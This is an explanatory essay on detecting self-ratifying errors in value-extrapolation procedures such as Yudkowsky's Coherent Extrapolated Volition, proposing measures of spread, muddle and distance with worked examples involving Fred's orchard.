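# Detecting self-ratifying errors in value extrapolation by comparing procedures and measuring spread, muddle and distance

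## How an idealization procedure can approve its own mistake

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. Some proposals for very capable AI systems would have the AI act on these improved wishes, because what people ask for today often rests on ignorance, haste or impulse. Any such proposal needs a procedure that models how people would change and what they would then want. A mistake in the procedure can be hard to find, because the improved people would be the natural ones to ask about it, and the mistake may also shape their opinions.

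The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him, since Fred wanted the diamond and will predictably regret getting box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

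The boxes are an easy case because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred of today, and anyone can open a box to check. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different code.

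An idealization procedure takes Fred from his present self to an idealized one. It fully specifies which idealizing operations to apply, in what order, and when to stop. Each operation is a single step, such as adding knowledge or removing an unwanted impulse. Yudkowsky calls the procedure a "dynamic" and warns that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

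### The four clauses and the initial dynamic

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on those extrapolated wishes of humankind that agree with one another. Four clauses describe the improved conditions. They ask what we would wish if we:

- "knew more", as in the case of the boxes;
- "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a much simpler way;
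- "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, although he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition;
- "had grown up farther together". People change one another, so the extrapolation should not model each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.

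The extrapolation should also count only those desires that a person would want it to count, and the procedure must be able to rewrite or replace itself. The designers therefore install only an initial dynamic, which may replace itself with a procedure that the extrapolated people prefer. Yudkowsky takes some comfort from this, since the initial dynamic then has to be satisfactory but not perfect.

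An idealization procedure still needs a starting point, because nobody can define "wiser" by asking what a wiser self would say. That question already uses the word. Yudkowsky proposes asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then letting that slightly wiser self choose the next definition, and so on. Each round inherits the previous round's mistakes unless someone notices them. Even the first round involves value judgments, since a programmer who turns "knew more" into code has to decide what counts as learning. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal in an online reference work, describes even terms like "know more" as complicated and value-laden.

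### When the answer comes from the thing under test

An idealization procedure *E* takes the present person *p* and produces an idealized person *E(p)*. The designers want to know whether *E* is sound, so they ask *E(p)*, because he knows more and thinks better than they do. *E(p)* answers from his own beliefs, values and sense of what a good reason looks like, all of which *E* made out of *p*'s. His answer therefore depends on *E* in two ways, since he is judging *E* by standards that he got from *E*.

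An idealization procedure has a self-ratifying error when the idealized people it produces approve of one of its flaws, so consulting them does not expose it. *E(p)*, the idealized version of person *p*, will normally approve of the procedure *E* if it is sound, but will also approve of it if it has such a flaw.

How much a yes is worth depends on how often flawed procedures get one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *E* is sound after a yes are the odds beforehand multiplied by

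P(yes | *E* sound) / P(yes | *E* flawed).

As a made-up example, the designers start at even odds that a procedure is sound, and sound procedures get a yes 95 percent of the time. If flawed ones get a yes 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and a yes makes the designers about 90 percent confident. If the likely flaws also win approval, so that flawed procedures get a yes 95 percent of the time too, the ratio is 1 and the designers stay at even odds. Making *E(p)* more intelligent helps only if it makes him more likely to object to the flaw.

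In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such approval to be common. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after idealization. If a process gives someone new values, then on this view it has also shown them which values to pursue, so they can easily endorse it. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", because this could be true of very many processes and very many values. For example, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might describe the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

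His milder case is more troubling because nothing in it looks like brainwashing. A certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, and that afterward she would call it a window onto a more compelling way to live. Knowing this in advance does not tell her whether to count the change as insight.

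### Lewis on methods that recommend themselves

David Lewis had met the same difficulty in the theory of evidence. His *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) deals with inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. People can use such a method to estimate almost anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader who uses these rankings to decide which magazine to trust must already trust the one that published them.

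Lewis says that a method *C* recommends a method *C′* if, going by *C*'s own estimates on the available evidence, no rival is more accurate than *C′*. A method that recommends itself is "immodest". In symbols, with *A* for the measure of accuracy and *e* for the evidence, *C* is immodest when

E_C[*A*(*C*) | *e*] ≥ E_C[*A*(*C′*) | *e*] for every rival *C′* in the class under comparison.

Immodesty is necessary for stable trust in a method, since anyone who really trusted a method that recommended another would take its advice and switch. It isn't sufficient, and a method gains little support from recommending itself. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal gazer who looked into the crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". Immodesty also doesn't require vanity. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, imagines a reader complaining that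 *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first for twenty-eight years running. But if the editors thought another magazine's tests were better, they would presumably have adopted them.

How many methods pass? Lewis's own answer in 1971 was surprisingly strict. He looked at a family of methods due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which predict from observed frequencies after adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the *k* kinds of thing one might see. If *s* things have turned up and *s_i* of them were of kind *i*, the probability that the next is of kind *i* is

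(*s_i* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

With two kinds and one observation, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next thing will be of the same kind, while λ = 0 gives 1, which is certainty from a single case. Lewis proved that, under a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, exactly one value of λ is immodest, or self-recommending, on any given sample. That value is 0 when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, so the self-recommending method is sometimes one that no reasonable person would use.

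Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had set up the equations wrongly and that the corrected equations make every admissible method in the family immodest, not just one, which leaves the test "of no value" for choosing among them. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, describes the correction, which is that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With that correction, any value of λ recommends itself on any evidence.

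Later work makes the result general. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, discusses "strictly proper" measures, under which every coherent set of probabilities expects to score better than any rival set over the same propositions. Squared error is the standard example. Say Anna gives rain a 70 percent chance and Ben gives it 30. By Anna's lights her own expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and Ben's is 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37. By Ben's lights the figures are the other way round. Each expects to be the better forecaster, and neither has made a slip. (The guarantee lapses when rivals may have opinions about different things. Under squared error, Anna would expect to do better still by having no opinion on rain at all.)

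Anna and Ben can at least wait and see whether it rains, but someone comparing idealization procedures may have no such check. On the view Carlsmith examines, idealization makes an answer about value correct, so there is no separate truth to score the procedures against.

### An invented example: Fred and promises to the dead

This invented example uses Yudkowsky's character Fred. Fred thinks promises to the dead are binding. He promised his dying father never to sell the family orchard, and he intends to keep his word even if that leaves him somewhat worse off.

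The designers build a procedure to carry out the clause "knew more". They give it a large store of facts and arguments, some supporting Fred's belief and some counting against it. Fred cannot hear them all, so the designers select items using change of mind as their measure of learning. At each step the procedure predicts how far each item would shift Fred's opinions, shows him the one that would shift them most, and records the shift as knowledge gained. The rule doesn't distinguish items that move Fred because they inform him from items that move him because they are well told, so the procedure counts both as learning.

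The most moving items happen to be vivid accounts of living families ruined by loyalty to a dead man's wishes. There are good arguments on the other side, such as that a promise is worth little if it lapses as soon as nobody is left to complain, but they are dry and Fred rarely sees them. After many rounds he drops his belief. He has also come to believe, from the same material, that an argument that leaves you unmoved had nothing to teach you. When the designers ask him whether they chose the arguments well, he sincerely says yes.

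The flaw is in how the procedure chose the arguments. The conclusion need not be wrong, since a fairer selection of arguments might also have talked Fred out of his belief. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, an account of Yudkowsky's idea as a moral theory, concerns what a person would think after more arguments, provided that they "weren't hacking my brain". It uses conditions the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds". Fred's procedure lacks this distinction, but applying it is harder. One test Carlsmith considers is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. A speaker who could convince anyone of anything would fail this test, but Fred's procedure might well pass, because the content of each story is what moves him. Carlsmith finds the test too narrow for this sort of reason.

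### By what standard is this an error?

One standard for judging the procedure is Fred's present values. If Fred were told beforehand how the procedure would pick its arguments, he might say that being talked round is not what he means by knowing more. The procedure would then have gone wrong by his present standards, even though his idealized self later approves of it. Yudkowsky's design also relies on this standard, since he insists that an extrapolation start from the current self's judgement of what is wiser. But Carlsmith points out that people can be torn about which procedure to use, just as they can be torn about what to value. And if Fred's present views about procedure are final, he can never be mistaken about procedure. Yet some people would gladly choose a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much.

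Another standard is whether the method does what its designers intended. Yudkowsky worries about an initial dynamic that "works as designed, but not as planned". The orchard case fits this description because the designers planned to add knowledge and built something that adds persuasion. This is an error even if the Fred of today would have enjoyed being persuaded. It would not be an error if the designers had wanted persuasion, so this standard depends on the designers having intended the right thing. Designers also have to separate what they meant the method to do from what they hoped it would conclude. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build a CEV and recoil at the result because the future contains no glorious deaths in combat, but their horror would be poor evidence of a fault in the method.

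The remaining standard is a moral truth independent of both Fred and the designers. If promises to the dead are binding, Fred has lost a true belief. If they aren't, he has reached a true belief by a bad method, and anyone who checked only the conclusion would approve the method. Not everyone in this debate thinks such a truth exists, and Yudkowsky does not claim that CEV has moral authority or that people who disagree with its output must change their minds.

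The LessWrong account takes an intermediate position. It holds that what is right, for a given speaker, is the fixed result of extrapolating that speaker's actual mind, and that tampering with the mind does not change this result. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing would still not be right. By the same reasoning, idealized Fred's approval cannot make his new opinion correct. But the fixed result has to come from a sound extrapolation, so we still need a way to tell a sound extrapolation from Fred's.

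### CEV's escape hatch

Yudkowsky planned for mistakes. If the extrapolated people do not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system replaces itself with something they prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. He presents this "escape hatch" as part of what extrapolation means, without an extra rule, and he expects the added intelligence to be used to search for errors and future regrets. He writes, "If we scream, the rules change", and if the system can predict that people would object, it changes the rules in advance.

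This handles many cases. If people would object, on reflection, to having a machine without a soul predict them, a working extrapolation would discover the objection and the project would stop. If a procedure gave Fred a false account of who owns the orchard, he could notice that it conflicted with other things he knew, provided he knew enough, and complain.

This safeguard works only if someone wants to use it. In the promises example, the flaw has changed the person whose objection the designers are counting on, so he doesn't object. The power to rewrite the procedure then makes matters worse, because idealized Fred keeps the rule for choosing arguments when he writes a successor, and the next Fred approves of it too. Extrapolating everyone else alongside him may not help if the same rule has chosen their arguments. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting procedures might settle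 into different stable endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good to live, but judging that requires a criterion that the procedure did not supply.

Researchers have proposed checks that use evidence beyond idealized Fred's approval. Some measure one extrapolation's spread (how far its possible outcomes differ), muddle (contradictions among the resulting wishes) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred today). Others compare procedures, for example by choosing Fred's arguments in a different way and seeing whether he still gives up his belief. The rest test the result against an outside standard, such as the verdict of a Last Judge, a person who looks at the extrapolated outcome before launch and can only answer yes or no.

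## Spread and muddle as warning signs within one extrapolation

An extrapolation is hard to act on if it could have come out several different ways, or if the wishes it produces contradict one another. Yudkowsky calls these problems spread and muddle. Designers can look for both within a single extrapolation, without a second procedure or an outside judge. Yudkowsky described the two quantities, along with a third called distance, as "ad hoc" and expected to replace them as he developed the theory. He illustrated spread and muddle with bananas but gave no formulas, so designers who want to measure them have to choose their own formulas.

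### Where spread comes from

If you would predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. There is spread if you have a 30 percent chance of wanting one, and Yudkowsky lists three things this could depend on.

Spread can come from quantum chance, unknown facts or limited computation. If your appetite tomorrow depends on a physically random event, there is no definite answer to find, however much the AI knows. Your appetite may also depend on a fact that is already settled but that the AI doesn't know, such as whether you have a large lunch planned. Finally, the AI may know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows from them in a reasonable time.

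Distinguishing these helps because they call for different remedies. The AI can look up a missing fact, and a faster computer or a better approximation may make a long calculation feasible, but neither remedy removes quantum chance. Where people's course remains unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for them to decide. An idealization procedure can also add spread, for example by presenting arguments in random order. The final outcomes alone don't show whether the unpredictability came from the person or from the ordering.

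### A formula for spread

If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a convenient measure of spread is

*S* = 1 − Σ *p_i*².

Spread can be measured as the chance that two independent runs of the same procedure end in different outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome is certain. In the banana example, where the two outcomes have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, it is 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42.

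If an extrapolation gives a 60 percent chance that Fred would want to keep working his orchard himself, a 30 percent chance that he would want to lease it out and a 10 percent chance that he would want to sell it, then *S* = 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. The highest possible value of *S* with three outcomes is 0.67, when all three are equally likely.

This formula counts any two outcomes as equally different, although leasing an orchard is closer to keeping it than to selling it. Designers can account for this by giving each pair of outcomes a difference *d_ij* between 0 and 1 and computing Σ *p_i p_j d_ij* over all pairs, counted in both orders. If leasing differs from keeping by 0.2, and selling differs from both by 1, Fred's spread falls from 0.54 to about 0.25. But someone has to choose the 0.2, and Fred's father might have thought leasing the orchard was as bad as selling it.

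The probabilities also have to be estimated, most likely from repeated runs. Even if twenty runs all end the same way, the chance of a different ending could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Uncertainty about people and disagreement among them

Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation of humankind that predicts, with 99 percent confidence, that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing with some proposition. The range reflects the AI's uncertainty about the share who agree. The remaining fifth or so disagree, and they would still disagree even if more computing narrowed the range to a tenth of a point.

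A little algebra separates the two. Let *q* be the share of people who agree, which may vary from run to run, and let *q̄* be its average. Pick one person at random from each of two runs. The chance that they disagree is

2*q̄*(1 − *q̄*) = 2E[*q*(1 − *q*)] + 2Var(*q*).

On the right, the part with *q*(1 − *q*) comes from disagreement among people within a run, and the variance comes from uncertainty about the share. In Yudkowsky's illustration *q̄* is about 0.8, so the total is 0.32. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, it contributes only about 0.0001 of that.

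Now suppose that humankind will certainly be unanimous, but is equally likely to be for the proposition or against it. The total is 0.5, and all of it comes from uncertainty. An AI that reported only totals could not distinguish a divided humankind from a united one whose position it could not predict.

Yudkowsky thinks some wishes of a whole population may be much easier to predict than those of any one member. An extrapolation could therefore predict Fred's wishes poorly and still be good enough for what he calls "emergency first aid" to civilization.

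### How wishing to be better changes the spread

Yudkowsky says that extrapolating people's wish to be better can increase or decrease spread. Someone may be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City. If the odds are even, *S* is 0.5. But if a nicer version of this person would predictably move to Australia, *S* drops to 0.

Spread rises when people haven't decided what sort of person to become. Fred might be unsure whether he most wants to be loyal or generous. A loyal Fred and a generous Fred would each have firm answers to a thousand later questions, but many of those answers would be different, so this one open decision adds spread to every question on which they differ.

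The move to Australia also shows that a fall in spread doesn't prove the extrapolation has improved. The extrapolation became predictable by replacing both options the person was considering with one that hadn't come up. This was an improvement only if the "nicer" version really is nicer, and *S* would be 0 either way.

### Counting the choices that don't fit

Muddle covers contradictions, as in Yudkowsky's example where you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. Yudkowsky also calls Fred muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

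Arbital describes a contradiction that is easier to count, in which someone choosing between pairs of pizza slices picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions. Experimenters can produce such circular preferences by selecting three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

Economists have long had to deal with inconsistent choices. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, worked with records of what consumers bought. They drew each purchase as a point, with arrows to the other purchases that the buyer could have afforded at the time and passed over. A loop of arrows is a contradiction, and their program looks for the smallest sets of points whose removal leaves no loops. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the idea works for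 choices of any kind. So one measure of muddle is

*M* = (fewest choices to discard so that the rest are consistent) / (all choices).

For the pizza eater, discarding any one of the three choices breaks the circle, so *M* = 1/3.

Houtman and Maks wanted to find all the smallest sets of choices to discard, not just their size, and the pizza eater's case shows why that matters. Discarding the choice of onions over pineapple ranks pineapple first, discarding pineapple over mushrooms ranks mushrooms first, and discarding mushrooms over onions ranks onions first. Each repair discards only one choice, but the winning topping depends on which repair is used.

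Arbital suggests helping this person by offering all three toppings at once, working out which one they would enjoy most, or leaving the choice of topping alone and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Another option is to ask what the person would request after learning about circular preferences. If the answer varied wildly with the explanation, which is a form of spread, Arbital advises going back to the simpler options. A procedure that always used the same explanation would show neither muddle nor spread, even if another explanation would have led to a different pizza.

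Interpreting *M* also requires a baseline, such as the value that random choices would produce. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and only two of them are circles, so someone who chose by coin toss would look perfectly consistent 75 percent of the time. Longer tests are harder to pass by luck. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people chose from 50 menus and on average would have had to discard 22 percent of their choices to be fully consistent. None of 10,000 simulated random choosers could become consistent by discarding fewer than half of their choices.

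*M* can take a long time to compute on large records, since Dean notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a record contains any inconsistency can be much easier. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) gives a fast way to check whether survey answers that should all reflect one ideal point actually do. It also proves that finding the largest consistent share of the answers is as hard as Houtman and Maks's original problem.

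### Counting the cost

*M* gives a slip between two nearly equal options the same weight as a serious conflict. The most widely used alternative is Afriat's efficiency index, from revealed-preference economics, the study of what people's purchases show about their preferences. Normally, buying basket *x_t* at prices *p_t* counts as preferring it to any basket *x_s* that cost no more. Afriat's index makes this condition stricter, so that the purchase shows a preference only if

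*p_t* · *x_s* ≤ *e* × (*p_t* · *x_t*)

for some number *e* between 0 and 1. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

In Dean's example, two shoppers, here called Mia and Tom, each spend $10 in each of two shops. In the first shop, goods A and B both cost $2. Mia buys one A and four Bs, and Tom buys two As and three Bs. In the second, A costs $3 and B costs $1, and both shoppers buy three As and one B. That basket would have cost $8 in the first shop, while Mia's first basket would have cost $7 in the second shop and Tom's $9. Both shoppers have contradicted themselves, and removing the contradiction means discarding one of their two purchases, so *M* is 1/2 for each. But Afriat's index is 0.8 for Mia and 0.9 for Tom. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*,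 interpret such figures as waste. On their reading, Tom's 0.9 means that he overspent by about 10 percent on at least one purchase, given what he was trying to get, and that his purchases can be explained without assuming he overspent by materially more on either.

Dean points out that a single crazy choice can send the index to 0, and that adding contradictions no worse than the worst one leaves it unchanged. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that it can equal 1 despite a contradiction if one basket costs exactly as much as another. The larger problem for value extrapolation is that the index needs budgets, and things like kept promises have no prices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) explains that the index works by shrinking each budget toward a fixed point and assumes that more is better, whereas Houtman and Maks's count requires neither.

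A compromise is to weight each preference by its strength and find the set with the lowest total strength whose removal leaves the rest consistent. Dean describes an index of this kind, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) covers a related one that reflects both the number and severity of contradictions. If the pizza eater barely prefers onions to pineapple (strength 1) but feels strongly about the other two pairs (strength 5 each), the lowest total is 1, because removing the weak preference is enough. If all three have strength 5, the lowest total is 5. An AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind might be able to estimate such strengths without any prices.

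### Wanting a thing only while one lacks it

These measures still don't detect the problem in Yudkowsky's banana example. Dean mentions someone who ranks an umbrella above a bicycle when it rains and below it when the sun is out. Observers who don't record the weather will think this person inconsistent, and they can correct the mistake by recording it. But suppose they also record whether the person in Yudkowsky's example has a banana. That person wants a banana when they don't have one and wants to be without it when they do. Each situation now contains a single choice, nothing needs discarding, and *M* is 0. If the observers ignore the situation instead, *M* is 1/2, but it is also 1/2 for the person with the sensible umbrella preference.

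The difference is that choosing an umbrella doesn't change the weather, while getting the banana changes whether the person wants it. A suitable test therefore asks, for each outcome *x*, how content the person would be while living with it. Let *v_x*(*y*) be the value that someone who has *x* puts on having *y*. The regret at *x* is

*r*(*x*) = max_y *v_x*(*y*) − *v_x*(*x*),

and this kind of muddle exists when *r*(*x*) is above 0 for every available *x*. Its size is the smallest *r*(*x*). If a person with a banana would rather be without it by 2 points, and a person without one would rather have it by 6, the muddle is 2, and handing over the banana is the lesser evil. On a rainy day the umbrella leaves no regret, so the umbrella owner's score is 0.

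### When the AI should stop

Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls the chaos in the system. His rule is that when chaos is high, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. If humankind's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. Humankind may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he counts that as a legitimate answer, which the AI must not hide by forcing a confident one. He sets no threshold for spread or muddle.

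The AI can stop on some questions and still act on others. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to destroy them but have no settled view on pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky also says that spread and muddle should count more heavily against a wish for the AI to do something than against a wish for it to hold back. With an *S* of 0.4, for instance, the AI might refuse to cut down an orchard on Fred's behalf but still heed a warning not to cut it down.

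The rule protects well against faults that make results erratic, but much less against faults that make them clear and consistent. An extrapolation that ends too early, models people too coarsely or follows contradictory instructions will often give scattered or conflicting answers, which make the AI stop.

### The orchard procedure gets good readings

Suppose the designers run the persuasive procedure from the orchard example 100 times, and in 98 of the runs Fred stops believing that promises to the dead are binding. Then *S* = 1 − (0.98² + 0.02²), or about 0.04. Suppose also that a fair selection of arguments would leave him close to undecided, keeping the belief in 55 runs and dropping it in 45. Then *S* for the fair procedure would be about 0.5. With a threshold between these values, the AI would stop after the fair extrapolation and act on the persuasive one.

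Muddle can improve too. Suppose that before the extrapolation, Fred's preferences form a circle like the pizza eater's. He prefers keeping the orchard to selling it, because of his promise. He prefers selling to leasing, because a sale would raise more money for his sister's struggling family. And he prefers leasing to keeping, because a lease would help her without breaking his word. *M* is 1/3. The persuasive procedure removes the preference for keeping over selling, so selling now ranks first, leasing second and keeping last, and *M* falls to 0. Removing either of the other two preferences would also have brought *M* to 0, but it would have put leasing or keeping first.

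The regret test does not detect the error either. Idealized Fred is content with the opinions he now has and with how he got them. The test treats an outcome as free of muddle when it satisfies the person who ends up with it, and a self-ratifying error produces such outcomes.

Low spread and muddle could even count against a procedure. Like the idealized person's approval, they are evidence that a procedure is sound only if sound procedures produce them more often than flawed ones do. Suppose 60 percent of sound procedures have low spread and muddle, since some honest extrapolations end in doubt. If the likely flaws make results erratic, so that only 10 percent of flawed procedures have low spread and muddle, a designer who began 50 percent confident that the procedure was sound should become about 86 percent confident. If the likely flaw is persuasion and 90 percent of flawed procedures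 have low spread and muddle, the designer's confidence should fall to 40 percent.

Clear preferences may also get more weight. In Yudkowsky's account of how to combine people's wishes, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 percent of humankind might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. A procedure that talked some people into neat opinions and left others genuinely conflicted would then give more weight to the people it had persuaded. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky doubted that these weighting rules belonged in the initial dynamic, but his worry was that they would make the designers' first choices too hard to change.

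### Consistent people with terrible values

A person with no contradictions can still want awful things. Andrews, who recommends consistency tests for AI models, says a model can pass them all with beliefs and goals that "could be terrible". Passing shows that some set of goals fits the model's choices, but not which ones. The tests still have some value as evidence. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues, who found that models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. But those researchers could check the forecasts against what happened, and nobody has a similar record for extrapolated wishes.

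The philosopher Sharon Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for imaginary people whose strange values fit together perfectly. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) introduces the debate with a standard example, someone who values torturing innocent people for fun. Such a person's choices need not be circular, so *M* can be 0.

A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, would say the torturer is wrong whether or not the torturer's values are consistent. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, once these have been made coherent, which seems to imply that a fully coherent torturer would have a reason to torture. But her view offers no way to certify Fred's procedure either. The procedure may have introduced the values around which idealized Fred is coherent, and a different procedure might have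 made him just as coherent around loyalty to his father. To know which set of reasons was Fred's, we would have to know which grew out of the values he started with, and we can't learn that from a measurement taken only at the end.

Street's best-known example of an eccentric comes from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses her point that the case changes if the man's preferences flip at midnight. He then regrets having booked an agonizing operation for Tuesday, because his earlier and later preferences conflict. The regret test would catch this. But if he is as indifferent on Tuesday as he was on Monday, he has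 no regret and no contradiction, and the only remaining concern is that his preference is odd.

### Measuring muddle before the repair

Designers could reply that they should measure Fred's muddle before the procedure changes it and record each conflict, including which choices clashed, which of them the procedure discarded and what led to that. In the orchard case, the record would show that Fred began with a circle of three preferences and lost the one based on his promise after hearing many moving stories on one side and almost nothing on the other. A final *M* of 0 shows none of this. The record would also show that the two other repairs were equally small changes, which might lead someone to ask why the procedure always chose this one.

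This is a real improvement, though the amount of muddle measured still depends on what the designers ask. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in language models. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about outcomes, from least to most desirable. When models chose between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average. The researchers then compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same rival, but on average only about 60 percent of the seven-step series met this standard. The standard is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail. Still, the same models would have looked almost free of muddle if the researchers had asked only the easier questions, which compared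 versions of the same statement.

The results also varied by topic. For models that reasoned before answering, 89 percent of the series about life and species were in order, but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. A single average could therefore hide most of the muddle in the areas where people disagree. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25 to 58 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 80 to 71. More thought can remove contradictions, as Yudkowsky hoped, but the score doesn't measure whether it resolved them well.

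A record of repairs also has gaps, because it lists only conflicts. If Fred had started with no circle, the procedure could have worn down his belief a little at a time, keeping him fully consistent at every step, and there would have been no repair to record. To catch such changes, the record would have to cover every change of value, and it would soon be very long.

Designers also shouldn't assume that every conflict needs settling. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, in the sense of having inconsistent desires one hasn't resolved, is sometimes appropriate. Fred may be right to remain torn between his father's wishes and his sister's needs. To allow for this, a procedure would need to be able to record a conflict as "left open", and designers would have to accept a higher *M*.

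Somebody also has to read the record and judge whether the repairs were good. Idealized Fred will approve of them. Today's Fred is a better judge because the procedure hasn't yet changed his mind. He could easily object to an entry showing twenty sad stories and no replies, but he may not be able to follow one that rests on years of study he hasn't done.

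## Distance between actual and extrapolated preferences

Designers can measure spread and muddle without looking at what Fred wants today, but to measure distance they have to compare the extrapolated wish with Fred as he is now. Yudkowsky defines distance as how difficult it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred, together with how firm the steps leading to it were.

### From the actual decision to the incomprehensible

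Yudkowsky's scale starts at the actual decision and has three levels beyond it:

- "Ground zero" is what the person actually decides. Fred asks for box A.
- At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. Fred wants box B, and telling him where the diamond is will settle the matter.
- At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky's example is Fred's wish not to kill Steve, which appears only when the extrapolation reduces his hatred.
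- At long distance, the present person finds the wish blankly incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky imagines far-future selves who value cheesecake enormously for no reason we could follow.

How distant a wish is depends partly on who is judging it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would class Fred's regret about Steve as short distance, alongside his regret about choosing the wrong box.

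Yudkowsky thinks only short distances are usually acceptable between humans, because people extrapolate one another badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. Yudkowsky lets an AI go further, because different precautions apply to it. Fred's current decision still counts, but the horror his future self would predictably feel may outweigh it, despite the added distance.

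### Hard to explain, shaky, or just different

Yudkowsky's definition of distance combines how hard an extrapolated preference is to explain to the person with how uncertain the extrapolation is, and one can be high while the other is low. Suppose a proof shows that a certain program will never do something Fred hates. Every step is sound, but a Fred who has never heard of computers would need years to follow it. In contrast, the claim that a nicer version of you would move to Australia takes seconds to explain, yet it may rest on a string of guesses about your character.

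How much a preference changes in content is separate from how hard the change is to explain and how firm the steps behind it are. Fred's choice between the boxes reverses completely, although the explanation is one sentence long and the only step is firm. Conversely, idealized Fred might want to keep the orchard, as Fred does now, but for reasons today's Fred could not understand. A single number for distance would not distinguish these cases, so designers need three measures.

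For content, they can compare rankings. Say Fred now ranks four concerns in this order: his promise to his father, his sister's welfare, his own comfort and his neighbors' good opinion. The persuasive procedure moves the promise to last place and leaves the others in order. Four items make six pairs. The two Freds agree on the three pairs that don't involve the promise and disagree on the three that do. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is

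τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs = (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It can mislead because it gives every pair the same weight. If the procedure had only moved the sister above the promise, τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, but that single reversal could still lead to the sale of the orchard.

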